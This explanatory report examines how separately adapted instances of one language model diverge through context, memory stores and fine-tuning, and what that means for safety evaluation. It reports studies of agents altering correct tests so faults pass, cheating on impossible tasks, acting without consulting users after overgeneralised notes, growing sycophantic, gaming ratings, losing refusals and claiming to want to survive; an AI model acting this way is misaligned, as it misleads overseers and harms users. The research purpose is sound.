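# How separately adapted instances of one language model diverge, and what that means for evaluation and oversight

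## What does it mean for two instances of one model to differ?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece, picks one, and repeats the step to build a reply. Companies have mostly released these models in finished form, so everyone using a given version used the same model, and a test of that version applied to all of them. But now chat products keep notes about their users, businesses train private additions on their own documents, and researchers are working on models whose internal parameters keep changing during use. Each running copy then accumulates a history, and copies with different histories can answer the same question differently. How much this matters for safety testing and supervision depends first on what differs between the copies.

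### Weights, checkpoints and instances

The *weights* of a model are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the output probabilities for a given input text. A *checkpoint* is a saved, fixed set of weights. The checkpoint that a developer tests and releases is the *reference checkpoint* for any copies later adapted from it. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* that each Claude model name maps to a single snapshot, that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and that a revised model ships under a new name. Some older Claude models also have short aliases that point to the latest dated snapshot, so a programmer who uses an alias can end up with different weights without asking for them.

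A model's weights produce output only when given text to process. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory, as opposed to the large body of data used in training. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the user's question, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), every earlier message, documents, images, tool definitions and results, and the reply itself.

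A *turn* is one input and the reply to it, and a *session* is all the turns that share one context window. An *instance* is one running deployment of a model together with everything it carries from its past, whether context, stored notes or altered weights. Two people chatting with the same service at the same moment are using two instances of one checkpoint.

### Why frozen instances are interchangeable

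A *frozen* model's weights do not change in use, and it carries nothing from one session to the next. The same input therefore gives the same probabilities over possible replies, whoever sends it and whenever they send it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls these two properties user invariance and time invariance. Current evaluation practice relies on both, because they allow a result from the released checkpoint to apply to every deployed copy.

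The same probabilities can produce different replies. The tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the mechanism. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every *token* (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then draws one token, usually using a pseudo-random number generator, and adds it to the text before the next step. With the same model and starting text, the run repeats exactly if the generator's state, the decoding settings and the numerical environment are also fixed. Otherwise, two users of a frozen model may get different replies to the same prompt, and that difference alone is not evidence that their instances differ.

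On real hardware, a model given the same text twice may not produce exactly the same token probabilities. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition, and on a graphics processor that order can depend on which other requests are running at the same time. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on four open models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran ten exam questions in batches of 2 to 16 alongside randomly chosen other questions. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where some run produced a different token, so the preceding text was the same in every comparison. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less.

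Shifts of this size can change the visible text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token, exact repeats of a prompt gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for llama3.1-8b. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently at different hosting companies, which is consistent with differences in prompt templates, serving software and quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory). Anthropic also warns that changes to request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally alter a model's behaviour slightly, even though its weights do not change.

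A frozen model given the same input produces only approximately the same distribution each time, so anyone comparing two adapted instances needs to know how much a frozen model's outputs vary. This variation comes from the systems that run the model and the load on them. It doesn't reflect what a particular customer did last month, because a frozen model has nowhere to store that history.

### State, and how it changes

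Pacchiardi and colleagues put the difference between a frozen system and a learning one into a short formalism. Everything inside the system that can affect its next reply goes into an internal state, *z*. This may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights themselves. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output *y* from a probability distribution that depends on both:

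y ~ p(y | z, x)

After the exchange, an update rule produces a new state from the old state, the input, the output and whatever feedback *r* came back from the environment, such as a user's correction or an error message from a program. Writing U for the rule,

z′ = U(z, x, y, r)

In a frozen system, U leaves the state at its release value, *z*₀, through every turn and session, so the output distribution depends only on *x*. In any other system, *z* can be different when the same question is asked on Monday and again on Tuesday.

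The output *y* appears inside the update rule, so chance has a lasting effect. In a frozen model, an unlucky draw affects only one reply. Hydari and Iqbal, who write the update of an AI agent in much the same form, point out that one sampled token can lead to a different search query or tool call, whose result then enters the agent's state. If the agent saves a note about what it found, the draw becomes part of its history. Two customers with identical habits could therefore end up with different instances.

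The state is hard to compare directly because it is enormous and most of its components don't correspond to any recognisable behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead follow psychology, which describes people by their traits rather than their complete past. Their *behavioural profile* summarises what a system can do (its capabilities, such as planning several steps ahead) and what it tends to do (its propensities, such as when it refuses). An instance's *trajectory* is how this profile changes as the instance accumulates experience, and they want evaluators to study trajectories instead of a single snapshot. They exclude individual facts, such as a memorised password, and affordances, meaning the tools and permissions that a deployment grants, from the profile because these matter only in particular situations.

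### Four levels, and one memory or many

*Continual learning* is lasting change in a system's behaviour that results from its experience after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where they store that change.

At the frozen level, each request stands alone. If a program sends a model single sentences to translate, the model is in the same state for the thousandth sentence as for the first. With in-context learning, information builds up during a session and is lost when it ends. If a user tells a chatbot that she is vegetarian, its recipes leave out meat until she opens a new chat. Storage-based learning adds a *memory store*, records outside the weights that the system can write and read in later sessions, so a nut allergy mentioned in March still affects a menu in June. With parameter-based learning, the weights change. An email assistant might train every night on its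 owner's corrections and come to write in her style without storing any notes about it. These weight changes can also affect the behaviour that made the model safe to release, because safety training sits in the same weights as everything else, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

An instance can combine these levels, and many products already use the first two kinds of learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely frames continual learning as managing context. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight changes after release as an active research area.

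Whether a system is frozen or learns in context depends partly on what counts as its input, *x*. Anthropic's programming interface keeps no state by default, so a program must resend the whole history with each request to continue a conversation. The model behind the interface is frozen if *x* is the entire request, but the system learns in context if *x* is only the user's latest message, because the earlier messages then belong to *z*. The same holds for a memory store, whose contents reach the model as more text in its context window. Up to this level, every instance runs the same function from text to probabilities, and differences between instances come from the text each one feeds into it, whereas changing the weights changes the function itself.

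Training a model once on a business's own data, before use, doesn't count as continual learning under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, because nothing adapts automatically afterwards. It still produces instances that differ. An *adapter* is a small set of weights trained for one customer and added to a shared model. It gives that customer's instance a different starting state, even if that state never changes again.

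Who shares the learning matters as much as where it is stored. Memory stores and weight changes can be separate for each user, or the operator can pool everyone's experience in one central model. Pooling preserves user invariance, because all customers use the same system on any given day, but gives up time invariance, because that system is no longer the one the developer tested. Separate learning gives up both. In intermediate arrangements, a group of agents shares what it learns and drifts together. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents that learn in use, mentions several coding agents that work on one task and read the same file of instructions.

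Stephanie Chan's *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), given at a conference on lifelong learning, uses hypothetical scenarios to show how far separate learning might go. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. In another, half of all adults have a personal assistant that continually learns about their lives. She asks how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be, because the answers limit which safety methods remain possible.

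### Two customers after three months

Suppose a lawyer and a security tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems and report the weak points) sign up for the same assistant on the same day. Both instances start from the reference checkpoint with the same system prompt, so their states are equal. How they differ three months later depends on the level at which the assistant learns.

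| Level | Part of *z* that differs | Lawyer's copy | Security tester's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | The assistant as released | The assistant as released |
| In-context | The open context window | A contract pasted in this morning | A network scan from the current chat |
| Storage-based | The context window and the memory store | Hearing dates, a preferred citation style, a note that client facts are privileged | Attack scripts that worked, a note that the network's owner has authorised the tests |
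| Parameter-based | The weights, and any context or notes as well | Drafting habits spread across the weights | Skill at writing attacks, spread across the weights |

In the first row, the two customers see quite different replies because they ask different things, so swapping questions would swap their replies. With storage-based learning, they would also have to swap memory stores, and deleting a store would return that instance to the reference checkpoint. In the last row, the learning is in the weights, so there is no separate file to move or delete. The operator would have to restore the old weights, which would also erase the useful learning.

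The essay on learning agents distinguishes updates by whether they are legible and whether they are bounded. A *legible* update can be read and edited by a person, like the note about authorised tests. A *bounded* update cannot move an instance arbitrarily far from its reference checkpoint. Text notes tend to be easier to read than changed weights, but both properties come in degrees, and the essay allows that some weight changes may be interpretable.

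The tester's note would be accurate and useful in its original context, but it might also make the assistant more willing to write attack code for someone who asks without authorisation. Changes to the weights could have a similar effect without any note. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a coding system becomes skilled in exploit techniques as a side effect of helping a security researcher with legitimate work. Nobody in their example attacks the system or tries to corrupt it.

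### Putting a number on divergence

*Divergence* between two instances can be defined as the average, over a stated set of inputs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard quantity in information theory for how far one probability distribution departs from another. For instances with states *z*₁ and *z*₂ and a set of inputs Q:

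D(z₁, z₂) = average over x in Q of [ Σ over y of p(y | z₁, x) · ln( p(y | z₁, x) / p(y | z₂, x) ) ]

One measure of the difference between two instances compares how probable each possible reply is under each of them. For each input in a set, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the first instance to its probability under the second. It averages these logarithms, weighting each reply by its probability under the first instance, and then averages the results over all the inputs. The final value is zero only if the two distributions match on every input in the set, and it grows as the first instance produces replies that the second would rarely give.

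Suppose both instances receive a request for working attack code with no mention of authorisation, and we classify each reply as complying or declining. The tester's copy complies with probability 0.9 and the lawyer's with probability 0.5. The divergence from the tester's copy to the lawyer's is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so evaluators have to state which instance comes first. Putting the adapted instance first and the reference checkpoint second gives most weight to what the deployed system now does.

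Full replies are harder to compare because there are too many to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. An evaluator would instead sample replies from the first instance, obtain the probability of each under both instances, and average the log ratios. The evaluator would need access to token probabilities and would have to keep both instances' states fixed, since otherwise the test questions would become part of each instance's history.

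The choice of inputs can determine the result. On a set made up only of requests for attack code, the two instances differ by an average of 0.37. If only one question in a hundred is such a request and the instances agree exactly on the other ninety-nine, the average is 0.0037, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

A large divergence can also be harmless. Suppose an evaluator asks both copies for the date of the lawyer's next hearing, and the lawyer's copy gives the right date with probability 0.95 while the tester's copy guesses it with probability 0.001. The divergence from the lawyer's copy to the tester's is then about 6.4, about 17 times the figure for the attack code, but it reflects only that one instance has a diary entry the other lacks. An evaluator who cares about refusals has to include requests that call for refusal, even kinds that a given customer would never send. Inputs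 drawn only from the lawyer's own traffic would probably contain no requests for attack code.

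## What does a private memory change when the weights stay fixed?

If the lawyer's assistant and the security tester's assistant retain what they learn only in a memory store, how much they differ depends on what the system writes down, which notes it retrieves later, and how strongly those notes affect the model's responses.

### How a note gets from one session to the next

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes memory in most chat products as a list of short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian". Software extracts these statements from conversations, at each turn in ChatGPT and at the end of a session in Claude. When the user sends a query in a new session, the software adds the statements to the context along with the query.

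The model usually writes most of its own memory. In the comments on Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), a ChatGPT user reported that he could edit, clear or disable his memory file but that the model made most of the entries. Developers can also steer what a system stores, and Herd observed in April 2025 that those building agents closely guided what the agents learned.

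A system can load all its stored notes into every session or only some of them. To select notes, it can turn each note and the query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and load the notes whose embeddings are similar enough to the query's. It can also have a second model choose. Pulipaka and colleagues reported in early 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all kept memory across sessions, and that system prompts outsiders had extracted suggested they usually load a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation.

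In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on old conversations more widely, and some users wondered whether OpenAI was now fine-tuning a model for each of them. In a comment on Herd's essay, the writer Gwern concluded that it wasn't, because ChatGPT either reproduced a fact from another session or didn't, and it seemed to use only a few sessions at a time. That pattern fits retrieval plus a written summary of the user, whereas fine-tuning would more likely have produced vague recall of all recent sessions. Another commenter pointed out that personal weights would tie each user to particular machines, but OpenAI wants to send requests to any idle one.

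Memory stores have size limits, so a system may have to condense old notes to make room for new ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, tested stores capped at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Larger caps preserved more of the meaning of old entries, but the exact wording often disappeared. This matters if the lost wording is the condition attached to a permission.

### Notes that work as instructions

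Agents often store procedures as well as facts about the user. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, lets an agent read and write files across sessions. A file of procedures is in effect a set of instructions that the agent edits for itself.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had Claude models repair small software tests that had gone out of date. The code was correct and locked, so changing the test was the right repair. In their notes, the models often wrote a procedure like "the code is frozen, so when a test disagrees, update the test". This works for those repairs but is bad advice when a test has caught a real fault.

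Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of scope. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the lesson of a history *H* is warranted, and sc(m) the situations that the resulting note *m* covers. The agent has overgeneralised when writing the note if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Suppose that acting without asking is fine in one context, c₀, and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows the note "in c₀, act without asking" does no harm. If the note leaves out c₀, the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that the next task's context, x, is not c₀. An agent can also overgeneralise when reading the note, by acting without asking outside c₀ even though the note limits this to c₀.

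Agents usually overgeneralised when they wrote notes about a user's instructions. Liang and colleagues had users tell an agent, during a minor chore such as deleting an old to-do file, that it needn't keep asking for confirmation. They then compared the agents' notes with what the users had said, on a five-level scale from permission for one action to permission for irreversible actions affecting other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

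### Can a new belief change a goal?

Herd argues in an essay that memory can change a model's effective goals without changing the values it got from training. The evidence is stronger for some steps of his argument than for others.

Herd predicts that commercial pressure will lead companies to give agents memory. He compares a frozen model to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns from experience that two fields on a form often get swapped. He adds that an agent that has used a lot of computation to solve a hard problem should not have to solve it again. His prediction has held up well. In April 2025 he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, and Liang and colleagues have since tested several models that write their own notes.

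He also claims that new beliefs can change what a goal means in practice. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian without caring any more about animals than before. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs, save that conclusion to its memory, and apply the same values very differently from then on.

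In the closest experimental test, by Liang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to prioritise speed on one small job. Depending on the model, a judge classified 77% to 99% of the resulting notes as standing goals, and only 32 of 575 tied the request to that job. The weights stayed fixed throughout, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 later faced high-stakes tasks with such a note in its context, it acted without consulting the user in more than half the cases where it should have asked, compared with under 1% without memory.

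A stored sentence can therefore redirect an agent, but the change here was smaller than in Herd's example. The agent adopted an exaggerated version of a user's preference but did not revise its view of who counts as a person. Arguably, it still aimed to serve the user and was wrong only about what the user wanted. If so, more careful notes might fix the problem.

Herd also thinks that developers will struggle to block learning that shifts alignment while keeping the learning that makes memory useful. Pulipaka and colleagues have some evidence for this from chat models. They tested whether irrelevant memories intruded on an answer, whether the user's stored beliefs swayed an answer that should have been neutral, and whether the model used relevant memories. Raising the similarity threshold for loading a memory from 0% to 60% cut intrusions from 50% to zero and swayed answers from 88% to 14%.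 But failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter was removing nearly everything. Letting a second model select the memories removed less but left the swayed answers almost unchanged. A prompt optimised by an automated search balanced these failures better than telling models to ignore memories by default. So separating the two kinds of learning is hard with current filters, though nobody has shown that it is impossible.

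Finally, Herd suggests that an agent which reflects on its beliefs and remembers its conclusions may settle into a stable set of values, for better or worse. His evidence is anecdotal. He cites reports that some ChatGPT instances have claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and that groups of models left to talk to each other have made radical statements, but he says he had not reproduced them. Liang and colleagues' agents wrote their notes during short, ordinary tasks, so we can learn little from them about what months of reflection would do. Herd's suggestion remains a conjecture, though he is right that researchers could test it with existing agents.

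### How early differences grow

An agent's own reply enters its memory and influences what it does next, so a chance choice can reinforce itself. Imagine a customer-service agent that starts with two notes, one about a refund that pleased a customer and one about a refusal that went well. For each new complaint, it picks one of its notes at random, does the same thing and saves another note like it. If it gives a refund first, two of its three notes favour refunds, and the probability of a refund next time rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For an instance that refuses first, that probability falls to 1/3.

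Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The share of refund notes in each instance eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The refund rates of two instances with identical customers end up, on average, about 33 percentage points apart. Real agents don't pick notes at random, and bad feedback can correct a habit, so differences between them can also shrink. Still, the example shows that instances can drift apart permanently even if their users are identical.

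In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed a more sudden change in a simulated service agent. They ran it for 100 rounds of conversation on the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until a collapse at round 60. In the logs between rounds 50 and 60, the agent refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten queries per test are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and the researchers compared the agent only with its own earlier state. Measuring divergence directly would require a second agent with the same history except for that one customer.

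The amount of experience needed also depends on the model. Liang and colleagues gave the models notes from the legitimate test repairs and 50 new cases in which the code was broken and the test was right. After one repair session, Sonnet 4.6 altered the correct test in 52% of cases so that it no longer caught the fault. Opus 4.7 did so in about 70% of cases after five sessions.

### One memory against none, or one memory against another

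Most experiments on memory compare a model with a memory store to the same model without one. If r(h) is the rate of some behaviour with history *h*, and r(∅) is the rate with no history, they measure r(h) − r(∅). The difference between two customers' instances is r(h₁) − r(h₂), and neither difference determines the other. Memory might raise flattery from 30% to 75% for every customer, which is a large effect, but every instance would still flatter equally often. It might also make one customer's assistant kinder and another's harsher, and the average effect could be zero.

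*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students used the study's chatbot for the things they would normally ask a language model, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers also had a model condense each student's conversation into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts by people who other readers thought had behaved badly. Another model, GPT-4o, counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

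| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

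These are comparisons with and without memory. The memory's contents may explain only part of the effect. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may influence sycophancy more than the user's context does. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. The increases didn't vary significantly with the students' gender or politics, or, for the two models checked, with how well the model understood their personality. This looks more like a shift shared by all the students' instances than divergence between them, although 38 people are too few to rule out moderate differences.

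The pattern differed for political questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed and explained government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation in the context. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, including the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings. But the match improved as the model inferred the student's politics more accurately, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini per step on a five-step accuracy scale. Since the students' views ranged from very liberal to very conservative, better matches imply that explanations for different students moved in different directions.

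Pulipaka and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They tested 18 models on questions paired with invented memory stores of 4 to 16 entries. In the 200 tests for intrusion, the median model failed 53% of the time. A model failed a test if at least one of its three replies used an irrelevant memory inappropriately. When the researchers shuffled the stores among the questions, the failure rate fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. The models and questions stayed the same, so the drop came from changing which memory store was in the context. It is probably larger than it would be for ordinary users, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memory and question that cause trouble. The same caution applies to the median failure rate of 97.8% in their tests of stored beliefs.

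*Memory-Based vs. Context-Only Conditioning Produces Distinct Behavioral Patterns in Stateful Personalization* (2026) directly compared different learner histories in a system that recommends teaching tactics to teachers. With the model and procedure fixed, adding these histories led to different recommendations for different learners in response to the same question. The developer wants this divergence, but the study does not report that the learners did better as a result.

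Liang and colleagues show that two harmless histories can push models' judgments in opposite directions. In one set of conversations, users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. In the other, users described a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam. The models wrote notes and later judged unrelated work. With notes about kindness, Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one 84% of the time, up from 52.5%. With notes about rigour, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, and when the user's poem was the better one, it preferred that poem only 24% of the time, down from 55%. The researchers reported the two effects on different items, each against a baseline without memory, so we can't subtract one from the other to measure the divergence. Still, a bereaved user and a student who had failed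 an exam could reasonably expect different verdicts on the same essay.

### Refusals and safety

Stored facts about a person can also change which requests a model refuses. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models memories of ten fictional people's routines, hobbies, plans and other details. They ran each model with five memory systems and sent it harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 14.5% without memory to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 9% to between 21% and 31%.

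Guo and colleagues' explanation is that innocent memories make a harmful request look innocent. If the stored memories include hiking trips, a question about starting a fire seems to be about a campfire. They found some support for this in Qwen3-8B, where adding memories to the context made the model's internal activity on harmful requests more similar to its activity on harmless ones.

These averages compare memory with no memory, but Guo and colleagues also varied the history by adding harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, disease or loneliness, while keeping the harmful requests the same. GPT-4o became more compliant mainly on requests related to the theme. Assistants for a user in debt and a user with a chronic illness could therefore comply with different kinds of harmful requests, and a single average refusal rate might not show the difference. The researchers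 also found large differences between the ten people when they adapted the requests to each person's life, but that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory because both the requests and the memories differed.

Personal facts can make a model refuse more often. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents given a short user biography, either alone or with a mental-health disclosure. Most models refused harmful tasks more often when given a biography, especially one with the disclosure. Because the two biographies differ by one fact, this is a small comparison between instances with different histories. The added caution was fragile, and under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek 3.2 refused nothing in any condition.

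Safety declines most in agents that accumulate working experience. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, for three rounds and save its strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The study compared one agent before and after, so it doesn't show whether two agents with different work histories would have declined equally.

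In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, no model did so. The researchers built a misleading pattern into the records, so the result shows that models will follow such a pattern, but not how often ordinary work produces one.

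Liang and colleagues found similar effects with notes that agents had written for themselves. After minor chores in which users waived confirmation, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, up from less than 1%. The chores all involved coding, but the effect was about as strong in everyday tasks.

Models that cheat at similar rates without memory can respond very differently to having it. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both cheated in just under 30% of runs without memory. When their memory contained notes from ten legitimate test repairs, the rate rose by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 for Opus 4.8. The rate for Fable 5, a stronger model, rose only from 18% to 19%, so more capable models are not always more affected.

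### Reading, editing and deleting notes

Text notes are usually readable, so a user who finds a bad one can correct it or clear the store. In many cases that will be enough. For example, a note that records a blanket permission to skip confirmation is easy to spot and delete.

Other entries show fewer signs of a problem. Guo and colleagues used only truthful, harmless memories, so a filter had nothing to remove. Such entries can also affect answers in combination. Suppose one note records that a user works in pest control, another that a neighbour's dog keeps her awake, and a third that she dislikes warnings in answers. A reviewer would see no reason to delete any of them, but together they could change how an assistant responds to a question about poison doses.

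Careful wording doesn't solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often an agent behaved unsafely after reading it. They also replaced the notes with raw transcripts, which preserve the user's exact words and their context. The transcripts usually did less harm, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of high-stakes tasks. Restoring every missing condition to the notes would fix only the errors that agents make when writing them.

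The model's use of a note may not be visible in its work. A user who asks which of two poems is better sees the answer but not the old conversation that influenced it. Jain and colleagues propose that chat interfaces show which stored details informed each reply. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, one broken permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users. In 33 of 60 runs, agents with notes altered the test that should have caught this error, and in 30 of those runs the altered test required that an unknown user be able to delete data. Anyone looking at the results would have seen all the tests pass.

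Instructions about how to use memory help somewhat. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision. This raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Guo and colleagues had agents identify memories that might make a harmful request seem legitimate and add a reminder not to rely on them. For GPT-4o-mini with one memory system, harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% rate without memory. With another memory system, the same method made the assistant noticeably worse at ordinary questions about the user's past.

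Deleting one note may also fail to correct a belief the agent has acted on for long. If the refund agent has acted on its mistaken belief about ratings for forty rounds, its store contains forty rounds of records that seem to confirm it. Even without the original note, the agent could draw the same conclusion from those records. The operator would have to trace everything that followed from the note, or clear the store and lose the useful notes as well.

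## What does fine-tuning on one customer's data change?

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It changes the model itself, whereas a memory store only adds to the text the model reads. A law firm might supply a thousand past requests, each with the letter a partner approved. For each request, training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the approved letter more probable, and it usually goes through the whole set several times. Afterwards, the firm's instance writes in the house style without any instruction in its context window.

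### A small addition to a large matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix *W* turns a list of numbers *x*, which represents the text at some stage of processing, into another list, *Wx*. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix, so each customer needs a complete copy of the model. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock took this approach with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Bedrock made a separate copy of the base model that only the customer could use.

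*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million weights. With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 weights, 0.39% as many as *W*. Training normally starts with *B* set to zero, so at first the customer's instance is identical to the reference checkpoint.

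The matrix *A* condenses the incoming 8,192 numbers to 16, and *B* spreads those 16 back over 8,192 places, so the adapter's correction is always a mixture of 16 patterns. This limits the kinds of correction an adapter can make but not their size, because training can make the numbers in *A* and *B* as large as needed to fit the data. A small adapter can therefore still make large corrections, and nobody can read it like a written note. An operator who keeps the adapter in its own file can detach it and recover the reference checkpoint, which is an advantage over learning spread through the original weights. But to remove a single bad lesson, the operator has to detach the whole adapter, because no separate line in it holds that lesson.

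According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA is cheaper and needs less data than full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning can produce higher-quality results. For Gemini models, Google lets customers choose an "adapter size". Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples and notes that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. A small business could easily gather a few hundred examples.

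### One server, many customers

A server can hold one copy of *W* and a pair of small matrices for each customer. For a request from customer *i*, it calculates

y = Wx + Bᵢ(Aᵢx)

Most of the computation is in *Wx*, which uses the same weights for every customer, so the server can process many customers' requests together and then add each customer's correction separately. In the example above, 256 adapters take up as much memory as *W*, so serving 256 customers takes twice the memory of *W* alone. Full copies would take 256 times the memory of *W*.

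Adapters also need not tie a customer to particular machines, although the commenter on Herd's essay expected personal weights to do so. Any idle machine that already holds the shared model can load a customer's small matrices when a request arrives, which adds a short delay. An operator can also add *BA* into *W* permanently, which removes the extra calculation but leaves the customer with a full-sized model again.

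Some companies are phasing out their fine-tuning services. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new customers on 7 May 2026 and from inactive ones on 2 July, and it will stop accepting them from everyone else on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, is moving more slowly. It plans to allow training of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and to run the resulting models until 14 October 2027. In June 2026, it also offered reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains on scores for the model's answers instead of on example answers, for o4-mini and, by invitation, for GPT-5. Hundreds of customers were using tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning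 gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

Google is still adding to its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash and "continuous tuning" as generally available from 20 November 2026. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, Meta's Llama 3 models, and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which could be tuned in only one region. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives 10 September 2026 as that model's end-of-life date in most regions, including the one that allowed tuning. Per-customer tuning is therefore still available in late 2026, but mainly for open-weight models and older or smaller proprietary ones.

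### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A customer's training data usually contain no harmful requests and no refusals. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a single quantity, the *loss* on the customer's examples:

L_user(θ) = average over (x, y) in the customer's data of −ln p_θ(y | x)

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the desired replies. It contains no term for how the model answers a request for attack code, so training can lower the loss while refusals get worse. Each training step changes many weights, including those that the refusals depend on.

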